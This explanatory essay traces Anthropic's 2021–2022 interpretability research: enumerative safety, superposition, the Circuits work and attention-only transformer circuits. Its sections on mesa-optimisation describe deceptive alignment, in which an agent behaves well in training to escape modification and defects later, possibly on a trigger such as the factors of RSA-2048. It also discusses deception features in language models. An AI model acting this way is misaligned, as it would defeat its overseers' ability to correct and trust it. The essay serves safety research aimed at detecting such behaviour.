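# Enumerative safety and superposition in Anthropic's interpretability research, 2021–2022

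## What the researchers feared and the tools they started with

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained neural network into algorithms that a person can understand. Between December 2021 and September 2022, researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, published a series of papers that pursued this for language models, the networks that produce text by predicting what comes next. In the last of them, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues suggested that a list of every feature in a model could help to show that it will never deliberately deceive people, a hope called enumerative safety. They identified the main obstacle as superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions and the features overlap. The proposal responds to a fear about what training might produce, which researchers set out in detail in 2019,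 and builds on a way of reading vision networks that a team at OpenAI made public in 2020.

### Neurons, directions and transformers

A neural network consists of layers of neurons that do simple arithmetic. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total, often one that turns negative totals into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs score well on some measure, and nobody decides in advance what any particular neuron will do.

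The activations of a layer with *n* neurons form a vector of *n* numbers in an *n*-dimensional space. A direction in that space assigns a fixed weight to each neuron. For example, if an input gives the two neurons in a layer activations of 3 and 4, its score along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A single neuron also corresponds to a direction, one that gives every other neuron a weight of zero.

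A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "this text is French". The working assumption in most of this research is that each feature has its own direction. The exact definition of a feature is unsettled, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three without committing to any. A recent review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts. Anthropic's researchers were more guarded in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024). They found the theory of features and superposition useful but wrote that it "still isn't that tested", and they thought it plausible that some features are higher-dimensional shapes.

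The language models are transformers, the design behind OpenAI's GPT-3. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model converts each token into a vector. That vector starts a running sum called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the sum and adds its own result to it. Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP layers contain the neurons and process each token's stream separately. The model turns the final sum into a score for every possible next token.

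*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) says that the residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. With dozens of layers, far more neurons write to the stream than it has dimensions, so it cannot keep all their outputs separate. The stream also lacks what the researchers call a privileged basis. In theory, one could rotate all its axes, adjust the weights to match and get a model that behaves identically, so there is no reason to expect any one axis to mean something. An MLP layer does have a privileged basis, because its activation function acts on each neuron separately, so it makes sense to ask what a single neuron represents.

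### Mesa-optimisation and deceptive alignment

Developers mostly judge a model by its behaviour. But models with different aims can all behave well in tests, and a model with the wrong aim might behave well precisely because it is being tested. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied the vocabulary for this worry. Its lead author, Evan Hubinger, was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a former OpenAI intern, according to the podcast AXRP (2021).

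Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is not an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything, though the person who designed it was one. Training is also an optimizer, since it searches through settings of the weights. They call it the base optimizer, and its scoring rule the base objective. Mesa-optimization occurs when the base optimizer finds a model that is itself an optimizer. That model is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses in its own search is the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to produce good scores in training, and no programmer writes it down.

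Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in the training mazes is red. An agent that heads for red things will score perfectly. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may navigate skillfully to the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues call this pseudo-alignment, meaning that the agent's objective agrees with the rewarded one on the training data but not robustly elsewhere. Testers can catch the problem if they think to try a maze with a blue door.

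Painting the door may not help with deceptive alignment, in which the mesa-optimizer has a model of the base objective and acts as if it were pursuing it to keep training from altering the mesa-objective. The paper's glossary defines a deceptively aligned system as a pseudo-aligned mesa-optimizer with enough information about the base objective to look fitter, by the base optimizer's measure, than it is.

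Their toy example is a three-by-three grid that an agent crosses five times, twice in training and three times in deployment. Training rewards reaching corner A, but the agent's mesa-objective is to reach corner B in as many of the five runs as possible. If it goes to B during training, the base optimizer modifies it to seek A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it is left unmodified and can reach B in all three deployment runs. An agent that knows these rules therefore does best by going to A during training. Hiding the current run number from the agent does not remove the problem, because its best policy is then to gamble by going to B some of the time.

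Deceptive alignment requires three conditions. The system's mesa-objective must extend across updates to its weights, the system must have some model of the base objective and of the fact that training selects for it, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues were least sure what would produce a mesa-objective that extends across updates, and thought it most likely where the training task itself requires planning across episodes. They thought pressure for speed should make deception less likely, because watching for a chance to defect uses computation that could go to the task. Pressure for compactness might make it more likely, since a deceptive model can look up details of the base objective in its surroundings instead of storing them all. They called the work speculative and wrote that the machine learning systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

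If its conditions hold, the argument does show that testing has limits. A capable enough system could wait for a sign that training is over, and some signs are hard to fake. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of the factorisation of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody could supply its factors during training. A more basic limit is that whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm inside it, and two systems could give the same answers on every test while only one of them runs a search. Hubinger and colleagues therefore wanted interpretability methods that could tell whether a model is optimising, and for what. They thought the methods of the time were far from able to do this, and noted that there was no formal specification of optimisation to check a model against.

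### How Olah thought interpretability could help

In 2019 Chris Olah led Clarity, OpenAI's interpretability team. On 1 November of that year, Hubinger published *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a post based on long exchanges with Olah ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence). Hubinger warned that everything in it was an interpretation of what Olah believed. Olah commented under the post that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views", and asked readers to credit any novelty to the wider circle around *Distill*, an online journal he had helped to found. It is therefore safe to treat the main outline as Olah's, even where the wording is Hubinger's.

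Hubinger listed four uses for interpretability, in Olah's order of importance. The first was auditing, in which developers would inspect what a model had learned before deploying it. If they found a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, they would discard the model and try again, which Olah called a "mulligan", the golf term for a free second shot. The Clarity team measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher secretly alters a network, for instance so that it classifies pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles, and another has to identify the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors.

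According to the post, the mulligan helps as long as the AI is not actively trying to deceive the tools, "via deceptive alignment, perhaps". Hubinger did not say whose caveat this was. Either way, the most important of the four uses was aimed in 2019 at ordinary failures like the red doors, and whether it would work against a deceptive model was an open question. Enumerative safety tries to address deceptive models as well.

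Deliberate design came next. Engineers who understood why their models worked could design better ones, whereas most of the field was trying things until a benchmark score went up. Olah compared this to building bridges, where someone who has only ever seen people pile up wood may not notice what there is to worry about in a bigger pile. Below that was feedback on process, or rewarding a model for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer, much as a teacher asks pupils to show their working. Olah and coauthors had already warned that this training might produce a model that merely looks right through the interface. "Microscope AI", a term Olah credited to a colleague, Nick Cammarata, came last. In this approach, researchers train a model to predict but never let it act, then read out what it has learned and use that knowledge themselves. Olah found this attractive but expected agents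 to outcompete it.

All four depend on the belief, which Olah knew to be unusual, that a network can be understood very thoroughly. Olah pictured a kind of reverse compilation that would turn the network into code people can read, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel but faithful to the original. He expected models to become easier to interpret for a while as they grew stronger, because weak ones lack the capacity for clean concepts, and then harder again past human level as their concepts grew alien. The post's evidence was that InceptionV1, a vision network, is more interpretable than the less advanced AlexNet, which is thin support for a prediction that extends past human level. Hubinger added his own opinion that the later decline might disappear if the overseer were a human with AI assistance.

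### Reading a vision model neuron by neuron

The most developed test of Olah's belief was the Circuits project, which opened in March 2020 with an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), *Zoom In*. The subject was InceptionV1. It has around 10,000 neurons, which the project's page at Distill describes as a large number but one that a group effort could attack. The essay made three claims:

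- **Features.** Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, often to single neurons, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
- **Circuits.** Weights connect features into circuits, which are subgraphs of the network that carry out a computation, and people can understand these too.
- **Universality.** Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

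Olah and colleagues called the claims speculative and compared them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Modern biology still accepts two of Schwann's claims, but the third was badly wrong.

The claim about features has the best evidence, and the strongest example is the curve detectors, a family of neurons that each respond to curves at a particular angle. When the team generated images to maximise a neuron's activation, they got curves. The photographs that activated it most also contained curves. As they rotated those photographs, the neuron gradually stopped responding and its neighbour in the family started. They worked out from the incoming weights how the neuron detects curves, and checked that the later neurons using its output detect shapes such as circles and spirals. Finally, they set the weights by hand, using only their own understanding, and obtained neurons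 that behaved much like the originals.

These tests meet a high standard of proof for the field, but Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they do not fully exclude a rare second kind of image that also activates the neuron. That gap is acceptable when studying vision, but not when trying to show that a model will *never* do a certain thing, because a rare second trigger is what the researcher needs to rule out. The team also found neurons that plainly had several unrelated triggers, such as one that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

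The essay works through a handful of example circuits. Between an early curve detector and a later one at the same angle, the weights form a five-by-five grid with the positive values laid out along a curve, so the later neuron responds to a small piece of curve at each point of a bigger one. Early detectors at the opposite angle inhibit it. Higher up, the network has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. These pathways inhibit each other over several layers and then feed into neurons that respond to both orientations. Olah and colleagues, who had expected a mess, stressed that such accounts are falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

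The researchers acknowledged that universality had the weakest support, calling the evidence "anecdotal". They had seen curve detectors and one other simple family of neurons in four vision architectures. If universality were false, the circuits approach would remain viable, but researchers would have to start over with each important model.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, reviewed Hubinger's post after the Circuits work had begun to appear and did not expect manual inspection of weights and neurons to scale. He also questioned whether clean concepts would be readable, since humans have concepts that are easy for humans, yet neuroscientists still struggle to recover them from the wiring of a brain. Olah accepted that scale was the main weakness. In a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he put the largest circuit anyone had carefully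 understood at about 50,000 parameters. The largest language models had hundreds of billions, several million times as many.

In the same interview, Olah described what success might look like, from most to least ambitious. At best, people would understand everything inside a powerful model and could be confident that it was not lying to or manipulating them. Failing that, they might understand enough of it to tell whether it was being manipulative at that moment. At the least, they would catch some problems with some probability, which is the mulligan described earlier. Deception had been a caveat in 2019 and was now one of the things that full understanding was supposed to rule out.

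### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Olah had changed employers by the time of that interview. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving to start a new project with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues". A forum thread from the time, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, records that Olah and Jack Clark also announced their departures. The new project was Anthropic, which dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. When it announced its first $124 million of funding that May, Anthropic (2021) listed circuit-based interpretability among the team's earlier research.

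Olah brought the method to Anthropic, but he was the only one of *Zoom In*'s six authors to sign the first Anthropic paper, and the research shifted from image models to language models. The stated motive was broader than deception. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues wrote that people were still discovering unexpected and sometimes harmful behaviours in large models years after training. They hoped that reverse engineering could explain these problems and perhaps anticipate them in future models.

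Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website where the team published, gives this sequence:

- **March 2020 to April 2021:** the original Circuits articles in *Distill*, on vision models.
- **December 2021:** *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, on very small transformers without MLP layers.
- **March 2022:** *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, on a type of attention head and its part in how models make use of earlier text.
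- **June 2022:** *Softmax Linear Units*, on a change to the activation function that makes more neurons understandable, and an informal note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*.
- **September 2022:** *Toy Models of Superposition*, on how small networks pack in more features than they have dimensions.

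## The argument for listing every feature in a model

In 2021 Olah hoped that people might one day understand everything inside a powerful model and be confident that it was not lying to them. Enumerative safety is a procedure for gaining that confidence, in which researchers find every feature the model represents, go through the complete list, and use it to claim that the model will never do some harmful thing, such as deliberately deceive people. The strong form of the claim is that the model has no deception features. A weaker form is that it has them, but none takes part in certain circuits.

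The strong claim is that none of the model's features is a deception feature. The weaker claim is that no deception feature plays a part in circuits *X*, *Y* and *Z*. Both claims are universally quantified, meaning that they cover every feature in the model. A single counterexample would refute either, so someone who has checked 9,999 features out of 10,000 and found nothing wrong still can't assert either claim.

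Other ways of looking for deception don't support claims of this kind. Behavioural tests cover the inputs that testers tried and perhaps similar ones. Most interpretability studies, according to *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024), focus on explaining single outputs. These explanations identify what contributed most to a prediction the model has already made.

Searching inside a model for one known feature can mislead. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of a vision model with a dog-head detector. The layer just before the detector will contain features for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head very well. A linear probe, which fits a direction to a property the researcher has chosen, will therefore find a "dog detector" in that layer even if the layer has no such feature yet. A search that finds nothing is also limited, because the result applies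 only to what the researcher thought to look for. Anthropic's team still recommends targeted searches. In *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (Anthropic, 2023), Olah and Adam Jermyn listed mechanisms worth looking for in language models, including machinery for deliberate lying, planning, reasoning about a user's emotions, and awareness of being a model in training. The list is sensible, but nobody can know that it is complete.

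### Known and unknown safety problems

The argument for listing every feature starts with Olah's *Interpretability*, a call for research in the 2021 request for proposals on AI alignment from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Olah divided safety failures into known and unknown problems. People can anticipate a known problem before deployment or easily see it in the model's behaviour, so testing will catch it and human feedback can reasonably be expected to fix it. An unknown problem is one that nobody thought to test for or would obviously give feedback on. Olah thought it was much less clear how to solve unknown problems.

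Training may fail to remove even a problem that people anticipate. A model may fail in a new context, like the agent that learned to seek red doors. In the extreme case, the model is deceptively aligned and makes what Olah, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, called a "treacherous turn" after training.

The proposed remedy came from software engineering, where programmers read code as well as test it, and a careful reviewer can catch a mistake that no test would have exposed. If researchers could reverse compile a network, as Olah had pictured in 2019, auditors could review it in the same way. The methods would have to be able to find algorithms that nobody expected, so Olah asked for ones that did not assume in advance what a network computes.

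Olah could already point to a small success in research on CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text. Researchers had found neurons related to race, gender, age, religion, mental health, disability, pregnancy and parental status, among other things. Most work on bias at the time focused on a couple of those categories. The researchers could also see that the model used some of the neurons in worrying ways. For instance, a neuron for Asian culture raised the probability of the phrase "I feel pressured".

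This is good evidence that reading a model can uncover surprises, but ruling them out is harder. Someone who reads half of a model's features may find something nobody would have searched for, and that find is valuable whatever the other half contains. Showing that there is nothing else to find requires reading the other half too. Researchers have since come to treat these two uses separately. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a position paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues, defends sparse autoencoders, the networks researchers now train to split activations into features, as powerful tools for discovering unknown concepts, while granting that they may be less effective for acting on known ones. Neither discovering unknown concepts nor acting on known ones requires a complete list of features.

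Olah wanted completeness in the long run, and his proposed standard was a theory of what every neuron or feature does, with a "proof by induction" that the theory is right. For each neuron, one assumes the theories of the neurons in the previous layer and shows that the weights then produce the expected feature. Olah added that the same process could verify certain kinds of safety claim. The curve circuits in InceptionV1 roughly met this standard, but nobody had come close for a whole network. InceptionV1 was by far the best case, and Olah estimated that about 30% of its neurons had been reverse engineered.

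Finding the relevant part of a model might save most of this work. Olah imagined researchers announcing that a subgraph with only 0.1% of a model's neurons is responsible for its social reasoning, so any deliberate attempt to mislead people would be found there. The audit would then be a thousand times smaller, but someone would first have to show that the other 99.9% does no social reasoning, which is again a claim about every part of the model.

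### The universal quantifier

Hubinger arrived at much the same requirement by thinking about deceptive alignment. Hubinger's June 2022 post, *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, stressed universal quantification under the name "worst-case transparency". If a model might be deceptive, understanding only the parts that happen to be understandable is not enough, because the deception may be in the rest. When *Toy Models of Superposition* came out that September, Hubinger noted that its strategic section echoed the post on this point and on "unknown unknowns".

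In the section "The Strategic Picture of Superposition", Elhage and colleagues wrote that they wanted confidence that models would never do things like "deliberately deceive" or "manipulate". They said it was unclear how to show this, but believed that being able to identify and enumerate all features would be a promising tool. They described a "universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation" as a significant step towards saying that certain types of circuits don't exist.

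A complete list of features could also help an auditor find the problems that Olah's request had called unknown. The auditor wouldn't have to imagine a problem to find it, because any feature the model uses to produce the bad behaviour must be on the list. Elhage and colleagues wrote that this would cover the network's behaviour "in a sense", a necessary qualification because an auditor can read an entry without recognising the danger in it. Some dangers may also arise only when two features that are harmless on their own act together.

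*Toy Models of Superposition* discusses listing every feature because superposition makes the list hard to compile. If every neuron stood for exactly one feature, listing the neurons would list the features. Elhage and colleagues therefore called any method that lets researchers enumerate the features a "solution to superposition".

### Deception in a model that reads crime novels

In a footnote to the same passage, Elhage and colleagues wrote that a complete list would make it easy to check that there is no "deceptive behavior" feature. They did not expect to get that result, because a model that needs to represent the world will represent the unsavoury things in it. They suggested that it might be possible to show the subtler result that all the deceptive-behaviour features "do not participate in circuits X, Y and Z".

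Suppose a language model learns to predict the text of crime novels. In one novel, the butler tells the inspector that he spent the evening in the garden, but two chapters earlier he was in the library with the victim. To predict the butler's answers under questioning, the model has to represent what happened, what the butler claims, and the difference between them. Training is therefore likely to produce features for lies, alibis and false confessions, even if the model never deceives a user. If a search found no such features, most likely the search missed them or the model predicts crime novels poorly.

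The auditor has to find out what those features connect to. X might be the circuit that produces the model's answers about its own past actions, Y the one that reports whether a piece of code passed its tests, and Z the one that answers questions about its goals. It is reassuring if the features for lying feed into predictions of the butler's dialogue and into none of these circuits, but not if one of those features influences whether the model reports a failed test. These circuits are invented examples, since Elhage and colleagues left the letters as placeholders, and choosing the real ones would take some care. Demanding that deception features never affect the model's output would be too strict, because a user may reasonably ask for the butler's next lie.

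Anthropic's researchers had to apply this reasoning two years later, when they found features related to deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* said that the mere existence of these features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, and that a satisfactory analysis would probably involve understanding the circuits they take part in. The features did influence what the model wrote, but *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) pointed out that nobody had yet identified the circuits through which they did so. The researchers had found some of the features that the footnote predicted, but could not yet say anything about X, Y and Z.

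### From every situation to every feature

Olah explained the logic most plainly in a February 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. In Olah's view, people most want safety research to let them say that, in all the situations a model could be in, it "will never deliberately do X". Olah's best guess at how to get there was to show that no feature takes part in the model's deliberately doing X, which would be some kind of claim about circuits.

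The plan replaces a claim about every situation with a claim about every feature. Nobody can list every situation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible texts 100 tokens long has 470 digits. A language model might have millions or billions of features, but a computer can go through a list that long. Programmers do the same when they show that a function never returns a negative number by reading its ten lines of code instead of running it on every possible input.

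Olah called this goal "very ambitious and wild and kind of crazy" and a "spiritual North Star". The two obstacles were superposition and the size of the models, and Olah was much more worried about superposition. The fear was that a model might have a feature that activates very rarely, along a direction nobody has examined, and behave totally differently when that feature activates.

Three months later, in *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah explained why claims like "a model will never lie" are so foreign to machine learning. The field normally measures expected performance over a distribution of inputs, but safety depends on the worst case, including on inputs unlike any in the distribution. A model that lies in one conversation in a million has an excellent average, but would tell ten lies a day if it had ten million daily conversations. If the lies are deliberate, they may also be concentrated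 where nobody is testing. Olah offered only one possible, slight simplification, that perhaps only deliberate failures matter, and said it was "very unclear" how to formalize this. A complete set of features might provide "a hook to enumerate over". Olah described the whole idea as vague and highly speculative, and referred readers to the strategic section of *Toy Models* for details.

No person could read a list of a billion features one by one. Olah hoped that features would form families, so that people could understand the list through its structure, as they can with a large database. Anthropic's researchers had seen hints of this in language models, where some neurons seemed to respond to a given token in a given language. If the pattern has no exceptions, someone who knows it doesn't need to inspect every combination of token and language. Olah accepted that AI systems might need to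 read the list instead, but then people would have to decide whether they could trust those systems.

### Where the name came from

The name "enumerative safety" came later than the argument, which Elhage and colleagues made in their strategic section in 2022 without using the phrase. Olah did not use it in the 2023 talk or in *Interpretability Dreams* either. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey and two coauthors at Conjecture, an AI safety company, discussed the section in their interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* and referred to it by its heading. The earliest use of the phrase that is easy to trace is from 5 May 2023, in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023), which puts it in quotation marks and cites *Toy Models* for it. The quotation marks may mean that people were already using the phrase in conversation.

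Sharkey introduced the name while looking for a way around the list. Some researchers had hypothesised, though nobody had observed, that the number of features in a layer might grow exponentially with the number of neurons. In that case even a computer could not list them all. Sharkey proposed studying how the features get built. A bilinear layer multiplies two linear functions of its input together, element by element:

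(*W*₁*x*) ⊙ (*W*₂*x*)

Each output feature of such a layer is a sum of interactions between pairs of input features. A researcher who understood a manageable set of primitive features and the rule for combining them might therefore understand an enormous number of constructed features without examining each one. Sharkey was encouraged by Olah's analogy that a person who understands a program's code understands what it does on exponentially many inputs. Standard MLP layers do not seem to decompose this way, so the proposal would require building models differently.

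Later papers defined enumerative safety more strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) called it an "ambitious dream" in which a complete list of features would guarantee that a model will not perform dangerous behaviours such as deception. Elhage and colleagues had described a promising tool and a significant step, not a guarantee. *Securing the Future of GenAI* gives a more careful history, in which the approach "came to be known as" enumerative safety, but its version would count a model as safe only if all its features are safe and desirable for the task. Any model that can follow a crime novel would probably fail that test, which is the result the footnote was meant to avoid. Some recent reviewers support the more modest reading. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), for example, treats mechanistic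 interpretability as one of several layers of defence "rather than a standalone guarantee".

### Five premises

Elhage and colleagues sketched the argument in a few sentences and did not set out its steps. It needs at least these premises:

1. If a model deliberately deceived people, features and circuits would carry out the deception.
2. The model's features form a definite set, and researchers can find all of them.
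3. Researchers can label each feature correctly.
4. Researchers can read the circuits that join the features.
5. The resulting account holds on inputs that nobody has tested.

If all five are true, and the list shows that the circuits that matter contain no deception feature, then the model will not use those circuits to deceive anyone, whatever the input.

Premise 1 extends the Circuits project's view of vision models to a behaviour that nobody had traced in any network. Olah had offered two definitions of deception in 2021 that make the premise easier to assess. On the weaker one, the model internally represents that a statement is false and produces it anyway. On the stronger one, the model also represents another participant in the conversation, whom it aims to persuade of the falsehood. Writing the butler's dialogue would satisfy the weaker definition, so auditors presumably want the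 stronger. The representations and the aim it requires are the sort of thing one would expect to find among a model's features. A model that is merely mistaken needs none of them, so enumerative safety does not protect against honest errors.

A claim about all of a model's features depends on premise 2. There has to be a fact about what those features are. When an audience member asked about this in 2023, Olah admitted to having no compelling definition and could only suggest that a feature is something like a fundamental unit of the network's computation. Even with a definition, researchers would have to find every feature, and superposition prevents that because the features overlap. They can't say anything about the features they haven't found, however well they understand the others.

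Labeling, the subject of premise 3, can fail because people lack a concept for the feature. Olah's team was at first puzzled by neurons in vision models that respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other. The neurons turned out to help detect the edges of objects, where a sharp foreground meets a blurred background. Other features might never make sense to anyone, and Olah had conceded in the 2021 request that the assumption that humans can understand every feature was "doing a lot of work".

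A label can also be accurate but incomplete. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 write descriptions of features from a small language model, and scored each description by how well it predicted the feature's activity on other text, with 1 as a perfect score. The first five features in one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57. GPT-4 described the highest-scoring feature as responding to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns. The label "the number 5" would be adequate for many purposes, but an auditor who wants to rule something out would have to worry about the other responses.

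If auditors could make the strong claim, they could skip premise 4 and just check that the list contains no deception features. Since they expect to find some, they have to read the connections between features. Olah's example was an audit for bias. If a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, the auditor can see the problem at once. But suppose that a neuron for wheels, women and trees excites a neuron for cars, nurses and waterfalls. The meanings can be paired in nine ways, and the auditor can't tell from the weight between the two neurons which pairings the network uses. Auditors have to separate and label the features before they can read circuits, so a failure of premise 2 or 3 also undermines premise 4.

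Premise 5 is the reason for looking inside the model, since behavioural tests already cover the inputs that people have tried. A deployed model normally applies the same weights to every input, so a correct reading of the weights would also apply to inputs that nobody has tried. The labels are the weak point, because a label that summarises the texts on which a feature was seen to activate is the result of a behavioural test of that feature, with the usual limits of such tests. Olah's proof by induction would remove the dependence on examples, because it derives each feature from the weights and the earlier features, starting from the input.

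Elhage and colleagues considered the easier standard of studying a model on one narrow slice of data at a time. In their toy networks, features that tend to occur together are often at right angles to one another and so do not interfere, which suggests that superposition would cause little trouble within a slice. They rejected this standard because they thought it unlikely to be enough for safety, which requires an account that holds on the full distribution of inputs and outside it. A model that misbehaved only when given the factors of RSA-2048, which are not publicly known, would look harmless on every slice of data its developers could assemble.

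## How the 2021 framework read attention-only transformers

Auditors need a way to turn a model's weights into statements about text before they can read the circuits that join its features. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* offered one in December 2021 for transformers with no MLP layers and at most two layers of attention. Elhage and colleagues hoped to explain known safety problems, find new ones and perhaps anticipate those of future models, but they did not yet base a safety argument on a list of features.

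"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes its work as "initial, very preliminary steps", and its models are tiny compared with GPT-3, which has 96 layers and alternates attention with MLPs. Neel Nanda, one of the main authors, told the AXRP podcast in 2023 that the findings about particular small models were less important than the framework itself, an account of what a transformer is as a mathematical function and which pieces it makes sense to break it into.

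### A sum that every layer adds to

Most of the models in the paper have 12 attention heads per layer. Each head works with vectors of 64 numbers, and the residual stream has 12 × 64 = 768 dimensions. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens.

The simplest model has no layers. An embedding matrix *E* turns the present token into a vector of 768 numbers, and an unembedding matrix *U* turns that vector into a score for each possible next token. The whole model is therefore the product *UE*, a table with a row and a column for every token. It can't use earlier tokens, so at best it learns which tokens tend to follow the present one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The 768 numbers are a compressed form of the table, and on AXRP Nanda advised interpreting the input and output tokens rather than these numbers.

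Adding layers does not remove this table. The residual stream is a running sum, so its final vector is the original embedding plus the output of every layer. Because the unembedding is linear, it can be applied to each part of the sum separately, and the contribution of *UE* remains in a model of any depth.

The same linearity lets researchers work out how much a later layer reads of what an earlier one wrote to the stream, even with dozens of layers between them. They multiply the matrix with which the earlier layer writes by the matrix with which the later layer reads. Elhage and colleagues call the product virtual weights. What a layer writes stays in the stream unless another layer removes it. The team saw hints that some heads and neurons do this by reading a vector and writing back its negative.

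### Where a head looks and what it copies

Programmers usually implement an attention layer by stacking the results of all its heads and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into blocks, one per head, and showed that the layer's output is exactly the sum of what each head would produce alone. Researchers can therefore study each head separately from the others in the layer.

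Each head has four matrices. *Q* turns the present token's vector into a query, and *K* turns the vector of each token so far into a key. The dot product of a query and a key is an attention score. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and these weights are the head's attention pattern. *V* compresses each token's vector to 64 numbers, the head averages the results using the attention weights, and *O* writes the average back to the stream. If *x*ⱼ is the vector at position *j* and *A*ᵢⱼ is the weight that position *i* gives to it, the head's output at position *i* is

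Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ *OV* *x*ⱼ

*O* and *V* appear only as a product, and the attention scores depend on *Q* and *K* only through the product *Q*ᵀ*K*. Doubling every number in *Q* and halving every number in *K* would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so neither matrix means much alone. The head has two parts, a QK circuit that determines where it attends and an OV circuit that determines what it copies from there and how that affects the prediction.

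The two parts can be separated by running the model twice. A researcher records every attention pattern on the first run, then forces the heads to use those patterns on the second run instead of computing new ones. With the patterns fixed, the scores for the next token are a linear function of the tokens in the text, because softmax was the only nonlinear step apart from a normalization step that the paper mostly sets aside.

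### From a product of layers to a sum of paths

A transformer is a product of layers, and products of sums can be multiplied out. Write *h* for everything the heads in the first layer do with their patterns frozen, *g* for the same in the second layer, and 1 for the residual stream, which carries its contents forward unchanged. A two-layer model is then

*U*(1 + *g*)(1 + *h*)*E* = *UE* + *UhE* + *UgE* + *UghE*

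Each term on the right is a path from an input token to a prediction. The first passes through no heads, the next two pass through one layer of heads, and the last passes through both layers. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion. It is appealing because every path begins and ends at tokens, which people can read, and because the model's output is the sum of the paths.

With 12 heads in each layer, a one-layer model has 13 paths. A two-layer model has 169, of which 144 go through a head in each layer. Elhage and colleagues call each such pair of heads a virtual attention head because it has its own attention pattern and OV circuit. In an exercise on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the reader builds one by hand. Two heads that each attend to the previous token can together fetch information from two tokens back, using only an eighth of their combined capacity.

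To find out whether virtual heads mattered in their two-layer model, the team froze the attention patterns and ran the model repeatedly. In the first run, they saved each head's output without adding it to the residual stream, so the prediction came from the direct path alone and the heads computed their outputs from the embeddings alone. In the second run, they added those saved outputs to the stream in place of fresh ones, which allowed paths through at most one head. A third run added paths through two heads. This improved the predictions only slightly, so the researchers concentrated on the shorter paths.

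The number of paths grows too quickly for anyone to inspect them all in a large model. With 12 heads per layer, 96 layers of attention would give 13⁹⁶ paths, a number with 107 digits. On AXRP, Nanda called the full expansion a "godawful combinatorial explosion" and said that nobody should try to interpret it. Nanda thought it sensible to pick out meaningful things and study the paths that connect them. That is a reasonable way to find out how a behaviour works, but showing that a behaviour never occurs would require an argument that the remaining paths don't matter.

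### Skip-trigrams and their bugs

In a one-layer model, each head's path can be described by two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The expanded QK table gives the attention score between any current token and any earlier one. The expanded OV table, *UOVE*, gives how much attending to an earlier token changes the score of each possible next token. Combining an entry from each table gives a skip-trigram, a pattern of the form "A … B C" in which an earlier A makes C more likely to follow B.

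Large entries in these tables were often easy to recognise. One model raised the score of "nes" when the current token was "K" and "Israel" had appeared earlier, as in Knesset, the name of Israel's parliament. Other entries reflected how the tokenizer splits text. The name "Ralph" is one token when it follows a space and two, "R" and "alph", when it doesn't. Some heads attended from an "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and predicted "alph".

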